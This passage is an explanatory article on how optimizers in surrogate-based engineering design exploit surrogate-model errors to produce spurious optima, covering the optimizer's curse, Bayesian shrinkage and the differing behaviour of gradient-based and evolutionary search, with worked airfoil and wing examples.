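# How Design Optimizers Exploit Surrogate Errors and Produce Spurious Optima

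## Surrogate models in design and the meaning of a spurious optimum

In engineering design, a surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow simulation or experiment. Engineers fit it to designs whose performance they already know, then use it to predict the performance of untried designs. Each prediction takes so little computation that a computer can search thousands or millions of candidates for the one with the best predicted performance. But the predictions contain errors, so the search also turns up designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. A spurious optimum is a design that ranks first in the surrogate's predictions because of such an error, but not in a proper simulation or physical test.

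### Designs, simulators and surrogates

A computer can only search designs that are described by lists of numbers. *NeuralFoil* (Sharpe and Hansman, 2025) describes the outline of an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, with 18 numbers: eight weights for the upper surface, eight for the lower, one that adjusts the leading edge and one for the thickness of the trailing edge. Each weight scales a smooth curve that mostly affects one stretch of the outline, and the curves add up to the shape. Each airfoil is then a point in an 18-dimensional space, and designing an airfoil means choosing a point.

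To find out how a shape performs, engineers usually run computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which divides the space around the shape into a fine mesh and solves the equations of the flow on it. A neural surrogate skips the equations and maps the list of numbers, or the surface it describes, to lift and drag. Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *ShapeBench*, a collection of aerodynamic design problems, list the cost of both routes for one design:

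| Design | Variables | Surrogate | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 18 | 1.2 milliseconds (CPU) | 0.5 seconds (CPU) |
| Transonic swept wing | 38 | 0.14 seconds (CPU) | 0.84 hours (GPU) |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | 16 | 1.2 seconds (CPU) | 1.1 hours (GPU) |
| Passenger car | 20 | 72 seconds (CPU) | 90 hours (CPU) |
| Delta wing | 2 | 0.1 seconds (GPU) | 450 hours (CPU) |

CPU times are for a single processor core, so the delta wing simulation would take one core almost nineteen days, though in practice a simulation runs on many cores at once. The airfoil takes little computing time even to simulate because its simulator is XFoil, a simplified program that Sharpe and Hansman estimate needs roughly a thousandth of the computation of full CFD.

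Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave each wing search in *WingBench* up to 4,096 surrogate predictions and 32 CFD evaluations. A prediction took about a second and a CFD evaluation about 30 core-hours. All 4,096 predictions would take little more than an hour, while running CFD on the same wings would keep a 16-core machine busy for most of a year.

### How the search works

The surrogate $\hat f$ is usually a neural network trained until the average squared difference between its predictions and known results is small. An optimizer then searches for the design $x$ with the highest $\hat f(x)$.

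Gradient-based optimizers use slopes. A neural network is differentiable, so a program can compute how the prediction would change with a small change in each of the 18 numbers, and move all of them a little in the direction that raises it:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla \hat f(x_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After some hundreds of steps the design sits at or near a peak of the surrogate.

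Evolutionary optimizers need only the scores. They start from a population of designs, keep the better ones, and produce new candidates by mixing and perturbing them. CMA-ES, a widely used example, draws each generation from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the draws that scored best.

Whether the search can get new true results along the way matters a great deal. Forrester and Keane, in *Recent advances in surrogate-based optimization* (2009), describe the classical loop: simulate an initial spread of designs, fit a surrogate, search it for promising new designs, simulate those, and refit the surrogate with the added results. In offline optimization, the dataset is fixed, often because further experiments are too expensive or impossible, so the search has to finish using the surrogate alone. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based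 Optimization*, describe this as the zero-round version of learning with queries. A search is still offline if the final design is simulated afterward, because the result comes too late to guide the search.

Engineers knew about this risk well before neural networks became common, when surrogates were mostly polynomials and statistical interpolators. In *Surrogate-based Analysis and Optimization* (2005), Queipo, Haftka and colleagues pointed out that several surrogates can fit the same limited set of simulations and disagree elsewhere, so whoever builds one must also assess its error. Fazliani and colleagues still cite a 2008 handbook by Forrester, Sobester and Keane on the danger that optimization will push a design out of the region where its surrogate is valid.

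### Surrogate error and regret

Let $f(x)$ be the true objective: the quantity the designer wants, as the trusted simulator or experiment measures it. Larger is better, so drag enters with a minus sign. The surrogate error at a design is

$$e(x) = \hat f(x) - f(x).$$

Positive error is overestimation, which makes a design look better than it is, and negative error is underestimation. The selected design $\hat x$ has the best predicted value among the designs the search considered, and $x^*$ has the best true value among all available designs. Regret, $f(x^*) - f(\hat x)$, is the true value the designer loses by choosing $\hat x$ instead of $x^*$.

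A short piece of algebra ties regret to error. Add and subtract the two predictions:

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) = \underbrace{[f(x^*) - \hat f(x^*)]}_{\text{underestimation at } x^*} + \underbrace{[\hat f(x^*) - \hat f(\hat x)]}_{\le\, 0} + \underbrace{[\hat f(\hat x) - f(\hat x)]}_{\text{overestimation at } \hat x}.$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive if the search considered $x^*$, because $\hat x$ has the highest prediction. Dropping it shows that regret is at most the overestimation at the selected design plus the underestimation at the true best one. Ma and Zhao (2026) restate this old result with a proof in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* and trace one version to the decision analysts Smith and Winkler.

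Suppose the best available wing has a true lift-to-drag ratio of 33 and a predicted ratio of 31, while the selected wing has a true ratio of 29 and a predicted ratio of 34. The surrogate overestimates the selected wing by 5 and underestimates the best wing by 2, so the bound on regret is 7. The actual regret is 33 − 29 = 4. The bound exceeds it by 3 because it drops the bracketed term, which is the difference between the two predicted ratios.

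If the search never visited $x^*$, the middle bracket can be positive, and it then measures how far the optimizer fell short of the surrogate's best prediction. The search causes this part of the loss, so a better surrogate may not remove it.

A surrogate can overestimate the design it selects without causing any regret. If it overestimates every design by exactly 5, it still ranks them all correctly. The selected design performs 5 below its prediction, but no better design was available. This follows from the bound on regret, which is at most $e(\hat x) - e(x^*)$, because a constant error cancels.

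The opposite case is worse, and Forrester and Keane give a clear example. They minimize a one-variable function, $(6x-2)^2 \sin(12x-4)$ between 0 and 1, which has a shallow valley near $x = 0.14$ and one about six times as deep near $x = 0.76$. Starting from three known points, they repeatedly evaluate the function wherever the surrogate predicts the minimum, and refit. The process converges on the shallow valley, where the surrogate ends up almost exactly right. All of the regret comes from the surrogate predicting too high a value at the deeper minimum, which the process never evaluates.

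A high-fidelity check runs the selected design through the trusted simulator or experiment. Forrester and Keane treat this check as compulsory and take the optimum to be the best *true* result so far, whatever the surrogate predicts. The check measures $e(\hat x)$ and so exposes overestimation, but it cannot measure regret, which depends on the value of a design that the designer has not identified. Sometimes the check returns no number. In WingBench, 4,009 of 6,629 requests for a CFD evaluation produced no score, mostly because the program could not build a usable mesh around the wing. Yang and colleagues caution that such failures reflect their software setup and do not establish that the wing is physically infeasible.

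The bound depends on the surrogate's errors at two designs, and the average error over thousands of designs barely constrains the errors at those two. Ma and Zhao give a deliberately extreme example. Half the candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The surrogate predicts every value exactly, except that it predicts 1.1 for one candidate worth 0. With 10,000 candidates, the surrogate explains 99.95% of the variance in true values, yet the search picks the one mispredicted candidate, and the regret is the full range of the objective.

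A surrogate can also have a large average error and still identify the best design. For example, a surrogate that predicts ten times every true value has a large average error, but its top choice is correct, as it would be for any positive multiple. A limit on the *largest* error would limit regret, because if no prediction is off by more than $\delta$, regret is at most $2\delta$. Test-set averages give no such guarantee. The two designs in the bound, the true optimum and the surrogate's choice, also can't be treated as random draws from the test set, because the search chose the latter for its high prediction, which introduces selection bias.

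### What makes an optimum spurious

A design $\hat x$ is a spurious global optimum if it maximizes $\hat f$ over the available designs and some available design has a higher true value. Surrogate error is then necessarily the cause. For the surrogate to place $\hat x$ at or above the better design $x^*$, the errors must satisfy

$$e(\hat x) - e(x^*) \;\ge\; f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;>\; 0,$$

so the advantage that $\hat x$ gets from error is at least as large as its real disadvantage.

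Read literally, this would make nearly every surrogate optimum spurious, since even a tiny error shifts the peak a little. In practice, a designer sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and worries only about regret above it. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate is safe at this tolerance on every possible set of candidates if and only if it predicts a higher value for one design than for another whenever the first is truly better by more than $\varepsilon$. Numerical accuracy therefore helps only so far as it preserves this order.

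A spurious *local* optimum is a design that beats all its near neighbours on the surrogate but not on the true objective. This kind can arise from very small errors. At a smooth peak of the surrogate, away from the limits of the design space, the slope of $\hat f$ is zero, which means

$$\nabla f(\hat x) = -\nabla e(\hat x).$$

At a spurious optimum, the true objective may still be rising, but the slope of the surrogate's error exactly cancels that rise. The error's slope therefore matters much more than its size, and even a small error can have a steep slope. *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) makes the same observation about simulations governed by differential equations, where mismatched derivatives can create spurious local minima even in a well-posed problem.

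*Jacobian-Enhanced Neural Networks* (2024) includes a small demonstration on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test case with a long curved valley and an almost flat floor. An ordinary neural surrogate had faint undulations along the floor, no larger than its general prediction error, and the optimizer got stuck in one. The paper's own network, which learns from slopes as well as values, had weaker undulations, but the optimizer still got stuck in them.

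In a real design problem the global kind tends to look like the case in *HFORD* (2026), on the design of tiny inductors for high-frequency chips. The optimizer finds a design whose predicted response matches the target almost perfectly, but an electromagnetic solver computes a response that is far off, even though the surrogate has good accuracy on held-out data. *HFORD* calls this the "optimization illusion". Fazliani and colleagues use the term surrogate exploitation, and Kim and colleagues use objective hacking. The optimizer only compares numbers, despite the cunning these terms suggest, and it cannot tell a high prediction that is right from one that is wrong.

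### Failures that have other causes

Many optimized designs turn out badly for reasons unrelated to surrogate error. We can identify these cases by imagining the same search with the trusted evaluator in place of the surrogate, regardless of the computation or testing required. If the search would still produce the bad design, surrogate error did not cause it.

Even with an accurate surrogate, an optimizer can produce a bad design if the trusted simulator itself has a flaw. Every simulator departs from the physical world somewhere, and a design can look better than it is because of that error. If the surrogate has faithfully learned the flaw, the design passes the high-fidelity check but the prototype fails. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a study of power-electronics modules, reports both kinds of discrepancy. For the designs that the optimizers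 selected for the lowest stress in a ceramic layer, the surrogate initially underestimated the simulator's stress value by about a quarter. The simulator's predictions of warping differed from measurements of real modules by 15% to 34%. Only the gap between surrogate and simulator is surrogate error in the sense defined here. If the engineers had used physical measurements as their trusted evaluator, the simulator's error would count as well, so one has to fix $f$ before calling an optimum spurious.

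The search can also return a bad design because the objective leaves out something the designer cares about. An optimizer that minimizes an airfoil's drag with no requirement on thickness may return a shape too thin to hold a spar or any fuel. Its drag really is low, as both the surrogate and the simulator predict, so the error is in the problem statement. The aerodynamicist Mark Drela, whom Sharpe and Hansman quote, considered getting this statement right the main work of computer-aided airfoil design, with trial and error moving from the geometry to "the precise formulation of the optimization problem". A missing constraint can also make a spurious optimum more likely, by letting the search reach unusual shapes on which the surrogate has little data, but the two faults need different fixes.

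Finally, an optimizer can stop at an ordinary local optimum of the true objective. A gradient-based optimizer that starts at $x = 0.2$ on the exact function from Forrester and Keane's example will descend into the shallow valley and stay there. This failure involves no surrogate, and the remedy is to restart from a different point. In their own experiment, which used a surrogate, the same valley was a real local optimum but a spurious global one, because the surrogate correctly predicted the valley but failed to predict a deeper one elsewhere.

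## Why the best-predicted design tends to be overestimated

A design can rank first in a surrogate's predictions because it is good, because the surrogate overestimates it, or both. In a large search, the top design usually ranks first partly because of error, so its prediction tends to be too high, even if the surrogate's errors average zero at every design and every candidate lies well inside the training distribution.

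Aerodynamicists measure drag in counts, where one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001. Suppose 100 candidate wings all have a true drag of 200 counts, and a surrogate predicts each wing's drag with an independent error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2 counts. The lowest of the 100 predictions is about 195 on average. The designer picks that wing and expects 195 counts, but its true drag is 200. Since less drag is better, the surrogate has overestimated the selected design's performance by about 5 counts.

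### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and proved it for decisions in general. They had in mind an executive choosing among investments whose value analysts have estimated, but the argument carries over to designs. It has four premises:

1. There are $N$ alternatives, each with a true value $f_i$, the value an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing would find.
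2. The decision maker has an estimate $\hat f_i$ of each true value.
3. The estimates are conditionally unbiased: whatever the true values happen to be, $\mathbb{E}[\hat f_i \mid f_1,\dots,f_N] = f_i$.
4. The decision maker chooses the alternative with the highest estimate.

It follows that the estimate of the chosen alternative is, on average, at least as high as its true value. It is strictly higher if there is any chance that the errors put the wrong alternative on top. Let $k$ be the chosen alternative and $m$ the truly best one. Then

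$$\hat f_k - f_k \;\ge\; \hat f_m - f_k \;\ge\; \hat f_m - f_m.$$

The first step holds because $k$ has the highest estimate, and the second because $m$ has the highest true value. The right side is the error at $m$. Since $m$ doesn't depend on the estimates, this error averages zero by the third premise, so the left side must average zero or more.

The proof doesn't require errors to be normal, independent or equal in size. Those assumptions are needed only to calculate how large the overestimation is.

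A trained surrogate network always makes the same error at the same design. In the third premise, "on average" therefore refers to the error at one design averaged over many hypothetical retrainings, each on a newly collected training set.

Oil industry engineers had described a closely related effect decades earlier. In 1971, Capen, Clapp and Campbell of Atlantic Richfield argued that the company that wins an auction for drilling rights tends to be one that has overvalued the tract. The petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer traces the term "winner's curse" to their paper. *On Competitive Bidding* formalized the hypothesis and confirmed that a company's estimates can be right on average over all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the tracts it wins. Thaler (1988) suggests a classroom version, in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins. Very probably, the average bid will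 be well below the value of the coins and the winning bid will be above it.

In the auction, many bidders estimate the value of one object, and the highest estimate tends to win. In design, one person has estimates for many objects and picks the one with the highest. The statistics are much the same, but the winning bidder loses money because the price rises with the overestimate. A designer who picks among equally good wings still gets a wing as good as the others, only without the improvement that the surrogate predicted.

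### How large the overestimation is

The size depends on how far the largest of $N$ random errors is likely to lie above zero. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ its density. All of $N$ independent draws fall below $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)^N$. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest draw, as Ben-Haim (2019) shows in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, and the expected value of that draw is

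$$\kappa_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz.$$

If all $N$ candidates are equally good and the surrogate's errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overestimation of the best-predicted design is $\sigma\kappa_N$, where $\kappa_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. The value of $\kappa_N$ is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.85 for ten thousand. When $\sigma$ is 2 counts, the expected overestimation is about 5.0 counts for 100 candidates and 7.7 for 10,000.

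So a hundred times as many candidates adds less than 3 counts. As $N$ grows, $\kappa_N$ approaches $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, but at 10,000 candidates this approximation is still 11% too high. Ma and Zhao prove an upper bound that grows at the same slow rate, without assuming normal errors.

Real candidates differ in quality. Suppose their true values are normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and independent of the errors. The predictions then have variance $\tau^2+\sigma^2$, and the highest of them lies on average $\kappa_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ above $\mu$. Part of that lead is real and part is error. For normal variables, the expected part due to error is simply the error's share of the variance:

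$$\mathbb{E}[\hat f_i - f_i \mid \hat f_i] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat f_i - \mu).$$

Multiplying the winner's expected lead by this share gives the expected overestimation of the selected design:

$$\kappa_N\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

If true drag varies among the wings with a standard deviation of 4 counts and the errors still have a standard deviation of 2, the fraction is $4/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.89$. The expected overestimation falls to about 2.2 counts for 100 candidates and 3.4 for 10,000, because real differences in quality now do much of the work of deciding which wing comes first. The table gives the expected results of such a search, in counts of drag below the average candidate (rounded, except for the first column):

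| Candidates | Selected wing, predicted | Selected wing, true | Overestimation | Best available wing | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 3.4 | 15.4 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 19.5 | 2.1 |

In this calculation, a wider search increases the overestimation, but it also increases the selected wing's true advantage, from 9.0 counts to 17.4. If a longer search returns wings that are truly worse, at least one of the calculation's assumptions does not hold.

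Smith and Winkler considered three alternatives with evenly spaced true values and gave each estimate an error with a standard deviation of 1. With a spacing of 1, the decision maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time, and the expected overestimation is 0.54. With a spacing of 2, the decision maker picks the best alternative 92% of the time, but the expected overestimation is still 0.21. The original article gave overestimations of 0.22 and 0.05, which were too low because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

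Even a single candidate can be overestimated if the designer adopts it only when it looks better than the existing design. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) works out a case that applies directly to drag. Suppose a redesigned wing truly has 2 counts more drag than the existing wing, whose drag is known, and the prediction error again has a standard deviation of 2 counts. The designer will reject the new wing about five times in six. When the designer does adopt it, the surrogate has underestimated its drag by about 3 counts on average, so the wing appears to save about 1 count when it actually adds 2.

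Hu and Tang also derive the formula for the best of several candidates and test it where they can measure the candidates' true performance. In their test, a language model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instruction. They scored every version on 600 questions, picked each round's winner using a small part of those questions, and measured the winner on the rest. The formula predicts what fraction of the winner's lead over the average version will remain on the other questions. Across nine settings, its prediction was off by 0.064 on average, or by 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution of true effects with the observed one. When they picked the winner using 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of its lead remained.

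This is good evidence for the formula, although Hu and Tang took its inputs from the same data. Their errors average zero by construction because they came from a random draw of questions, but a surrogate's errors are not guaranteed to average zero.

### Shrinking the winning prediction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each prediction as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the designer knew beforehand. That prior knowledge takes the form of a probability distribution over true values. In the normal case, Bayes' rule gives the corrected prediction

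$$\tilde f_i = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat f_i - \mu),$$

which moves every prediction towards the mean by the same proportion. With the numbers above, the factor is 16/20, or 0.8. Suppose the average wing has 200 counts of drag and the best of 10,000 has a predicted drag of 182.8. The correction keeps 80% of its 17.2-count lead and gives 186.2 counts, which matches the expected true value in the table.

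The correction formula doesn't include the number of candidates. A prediction of 182.8 is corrected to 186.2 whether the designer looked at a hundred wings or a million. A larger search produces a more extreme winner, and a more extreme prediction gets a larger correction, so the formula already accounts for the size of the search.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that the corrected prediction does not, on average, overestimate the winning design. By definition, the corrected prediction $\tilde f_i$ is the average true value of design $i$ given all the predictions. The choice of winner depends only on the predictions, so once they are known, the winner is known too, and its average true value equals its corrected prediction.

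Smith and Winkler attribute the difference between the raw and corrected predictions to "proper conditioning", in a passage quoted in a comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The raw predictions are unbiased given the true values, but the designer doesn't know those when choosing. The designer does know the raw predictions, and the corrected predictions are unbiased given them.

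When all the errors have the same variance, the correction applies the same increasing linear function to every prediction, so the ranking doesn't change. The designer chooses the same wing, with the same regret, but has a more accurate estimate of its drag. That estimate can still affect whether the wing should replace an existing one. If the company already flies a wing with a measured drag of 185 counts, the raw prediction of 182.8 favours replacing it, while the corrected 186.2 favours keeping it.

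The existing wing has no prediction error, so that comparison already involves unequal error variances. In general, each design has its own error variance $\sigma_i^2$ and its own factor $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma_i^2)$. Suppose wing A has a predicted advantage of 12 counts over the average, with an error standard deviation of 2 counts, and wing B has a predicted advantage of 15 counts, with an error standard deviation of 4. The factors are 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, which reduce their expected advantages to 9.6 and 7.5 counts, so the designer should choose A.

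Another commenter on the same essay illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many coins it holds. The first label is exact and reads 50. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. The box with the highest label therefore holds five fewer coins than the one with the exact label.

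If the prior is right, choosing by corrected predictions gives a design at least as good, on average, as choosing by raw ones, because it picks the design with the highest expected true value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also shows that some bias returns if the designer's prior differs from the actual distribution of true values. A very wide prior, chosen because the designer knows little about those values, hardly shrinks the predictions.

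Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical model for this problem, in which the estimates help determine the mean they shrink towards. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician recalls that he also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis in an article published a year after theirs. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) applies shrinkage to online experiments.

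A designer can roughly estimate $\tau$ the same way. If the predictions have a variance of 20 across candidates and the errors on held-out designs have a variance of 4, the difference of 16 is an estimate of $\tau^2$. Hu and Tang tried this kind of estimate on their instructions, using 16 test questions. The winners' average lead was 5.0 percentage points too high before shrinkage and within 0.6 points of the held-out value after it.

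### How well the premises fit a neural surrogate

Training a network to minimize squared error works against the third premise. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average true value given the available information, and that average is already corrected in the sense above. If a surrogate always predicted this average, the best-predicted design in a random batch from the training distribution wouldn't be overestimated on average. Real networks also fit chance patterns in their training data, so they usually fall somewhat short of this.

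A designer can find out how much to shrink the predictions by plotting true values against predictions for held-out designs. A slope of 0.8 means the predictions need the shrinkage used in the example, while a slope of 1 means they need none, and shrinking them anyway would underestimate the best-predicted design. The slope applies only to designs that resemble the held-out ones, and an optimizer's designs may not, because it doesn't pick them at random from the same distribution.

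The calculation also assumed independent errors, which is clearly wrong for neighbouring designs. A network is a fairly smooth function, so if it predicts too little drag for one wing, it will usually do the same for a slightly different wing. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of this correlation with two equally good alternatives, each equally likely to have an estimate that is too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always identical, the two estimates are equal and are too high only half the time, so the average overestimation disappears.

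Correlation therefore reduces the effective number of candidates. If 10,000 equally good wings fall into 100 families, and the wings in each family share the same error, the expected overestimation is about 5.0 counts instead of 7.7. Ma and Zhao note that when errors are correlated, metric entropy, which reflects how many distinguishable candidates the set contains, replaces $\ln N$.

This helps less than it may seem to, because an optimizer that moves through a continuous space can reach far more designs than anyone would list, and the number of distinct regions multiplies with every variable. NeuralFoil, for example, describes an airfoil with 18 numbers. If the error were independent between the upper and lower half of each number's range, there would be $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, separate regions. With errors of 2 counts and equally good designs, the expected overestimation would be about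 9.2 counts even if the search looked at only one design in each region.

Shared errors also make the runners-up a poor fallback. If the surrogate badly overestimates the top-ranked design, the next designs on the list may be similar and have the same error. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in WingBench, where reordering a fixed list of promising wings couldn't avoid the surrogate errors that the wings shared.

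Far from the training data, errors may not average to zero. If no training design had a certain kind of flow separation, every network trained on such data may miss it, and retraining on another sample of the same kind won't cancel the error. This bias adds directly to the overestimation of any design in that region. The surrogate in WingBench learned only from converged simulations, and Yang and colleagues report that it often predicts strong scores in regions where the simulation is unreliable.

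The overestimation can also be small. In one WingBench run, the main surrogate stayed within 0.5% of the simulated value, although an additional predictor that the AI agent fitted while searching for wings became about 12% too optimistic.

Unequal error variance can cause the largest overestimation. In the earlier example of 10,000 wings, true drag varies with a standard deviation of 4 counts and the surrogate's error has a standard deviation of 2 counts. If the error's standard deviation is instead 10 counts on 100 unusually shaped wings, the root-mean-square error over all the wings rises only from 2.0 to 2.2 counts. A designer who put 2.2 counts into the simple formula would expect an overestimation of about 4 counts.

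The search will almost always select one of the 100 unusual wings. The surrogate's top-ranked unusual wing has a predicted advantage of about 27 counts over the average wing, compared with 17 for the top-ranked ordinary wing. The unusual wing's true advantage is only about 4 counts, so the surrogate overestimates it by about 23. The ordinary wing, which the search passes over, has a true advantage of nearly 14 counts.

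Shrinkage with the right variances would reverse this choice. The factor for the unusual wings is 16/116, or 0.14, which cuts their best prediction from 27 counts to about 4, while the ordinary wing keeps 80% of its lead. But the designer would have to know which wings have the large errors, and the average error on held-out designs doesn't show that.

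## How gradient-based and evolutionary search reach regions of surrogate error

The calculations so far started from an existing list of candidates. An optimizer instead generates candidates as it runs, using the predictions for earlier designs to choose which designs to try next, so an overestimate at one design changes where it searches afterwards. Gradient-based and evolutionary optimizers both work this way, but they are susceptible to different kinds of error.

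### True slope plus error slope

The surrogate is the true objective plus the error, so its gradient is also a sum:

$$\nabla \hat f(x) = \nabla f(x) + \nabla e(x).$$

A gradient-based optimizer can compute only the left side. If it takes a small step $\eta\nabla\hat f$, the true objective and the error change by approximately

$$\Delta f \approx \eta\left(\|\nabla f\|^2 + \nabla f\cdot\nabla e\right), \qquad \Delta e \approx \eta\left(\|\nabla e\|^2 + \nabla f\cdot\nabla e\right).$$

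Far from the true optimum, $\nabla f$ is usually large and most of the predicted improvement is real. Near it, $\nabla f$ and $\Delta f$ both shrink to zero, but $\Delta e$ approaches $\eta\|\nabla e\|^2$, which is positive whichever direction $\nabla e$ points. From there on, the prediction improves only because the overestimation grows.

A two-variable example shows the whole course of such a search. Let the true objective be $-x^2-y^2$, which is best at (0, 0), and let the surrogate add an error of $2y$. Gradient ascent from (1, 0) then moves in a straight line to the surrogate's peak at (0, 1):

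| Design | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the start | −1 | −1 |
| (0.5, 0.5), halfway | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1), the end | 1 | −1 |

The predicted value rises along the whole path, but the true value improves over the first half and returns to its starting value over the second. With $\eta = 0.1$, the search is about halfway after three steps, so stopping there would give a better design than letting it converge. In the standard offline procedure that Kim and colleagues describe, the optimizer runs for a set number of steps $T$ and returns the last design, but the predictions alone don't show which $T$ is best.

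*Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* bounds how far such a search can end from the true optimum. The bound requires a true objective with a single peak that curves downwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction. At the surrogate's peak the two slopes cancel, so they have the same length. The true slope grows by at least $\mu$ for each unit of distance from the true optimum, and therefore

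$$\|\hat x - x^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla e(\hat x)\|}{\mu}.$$

In the example, the error's slope and $\mu$ are both 2, so the bound is 1, which is also the actual distance. The formula does not include the size of the error.

### Why a small error can have a steep slope

An error of $a\sin(\omega x)$ never exceeds $a$, but its slope reaches $a\omega$. Training a network only on function values penalizes $a$ but not $\omega$, so a narrow ripple adds no more to the training loss than a wide one of the same height.

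*Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) reports experiments in which an optimizer accepted steps proposed by a neural surrogate only if they passed a check against the true function. The optimizer accepted 70% of the proposed steps when the surrogate was trained on slopes as well as values, but only 15% when the training loss left out the slopes.

Slope data help little when they are poor. On a noisy simulation problem in the same work, each value was an average of ten runs, but the slopes came from differences between the noisy runs, and the optimizer accepted 16% of the proposals. Differencing magnifies noise, so if two drag values each have an independent error of 1 count and the designs are 0.01 apart, the estimated slope between them is off by about 141 counts per unit.

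Many datasets contain no slopes. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes a workaround that Hoang and colleagues proposed in 2025. They train the surrogate on pairs of known designs, because the difference between two true values equals the slope integrated along the path between them. This training doesn't penalize a constant error, which is reasonable because such an error doesn't change how the designs rank. But the pairs provide information only about slopes along the lines that join known designs.

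### Many small changes that add up

A steep error slope matters more when the design has many variables. Suppose the search may move each of $n$ variables by at most $\epsilon$. The error grows fastest if every variable moves in whichever direction raises it:

$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}\right), \qquad \Delta e \approx \epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}\right| = \epsilon m n,$$

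where $m$ is the average size of the slopes. If the variables move up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical change is only about $\epsilon m\sqrt n$.

If an airfoil has 18 design variables, and moving any one of them by 1% of its range changes the surrogate's drag error by 0.1 counts, then moving all 18 by 5% in random directions typically changes the error by about 2 counts, while moving them all in the worst directions changes it by 9. Test designs chosen without regard to their predictions mostly differ in random directions, so a held-out test is unlikely to reveal the 9-count change.

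Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain a weakness of image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Their method changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the slope. Changing the pixels in images of handwritten digits by a quarter of the pixel range raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a neural network to 89.4%. When they added random noise of the same size to the training images, the network still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial ones. Training on adversarial images reduced the rate to 17.9%.

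Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, found that the effect of an aligned change grows like $\sqrt n$, not in proportion to $n$ as Goodfellow and colleagues had expected. Networks with more inputs normally start training with smaller weights, which makes typical slopes shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. They proved the $\sqrt n$ growth for most common architectures before training, and in their experiments it persisted afterwards unless they regularized the network strongly. If the same holds for a surrogate, going from 18 variables to 1,800 would make an aligned change about ten times as damaging, while the effect of a random change would stay the same.

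The calculation treats the network as linear over the whole step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption on image classifiers and found it false. The original and altered images lay in different linear pieces of the network, and the network bent more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The argument therefore helps explain why aligned changes do so much harm, but it can't reliably calculate the harm of a long step.

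A gradient-based optimizer working on a surrogate and an attacker trying to fool a classifier both follow the slope of a learned function with respect to its input, and both can exploit errors in a function with good average accuracy. The attacker keeps the change to the input small enough that the correct label stays the same, so any change in the classifier's output is an error. A designer, however, wants the true objective to change, and some of the predicted gain is usually real, though only a simulation can show how much.

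Designs also move much further than adversarial images do. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) offers a closer comparison. Its images were optimized for a classifier's score and did not have to resemble real pictures. Both gradient ascent and evolutionary search found images that people could not recognize but that networks classified with over 99% confidence. Unlike a classifier's confidence, which cannot exceed 100%, a surrogate's prediction may have no upper limit.

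### Two errors, two searches

Two one-variable examples show the different kinds of error that gradient-based and evolutionary optimizers find. In both, the true objective is $-x^2$, whose maximum is at zero, and the training data lie between −1 and 1.

**A wide error.** The first surrogate adds $0.1x^3$:

$$\hat f(x) = -x^2 + 0.1x^3, \qquad \hat f'(x) = x\,(0.3x - 2).$$

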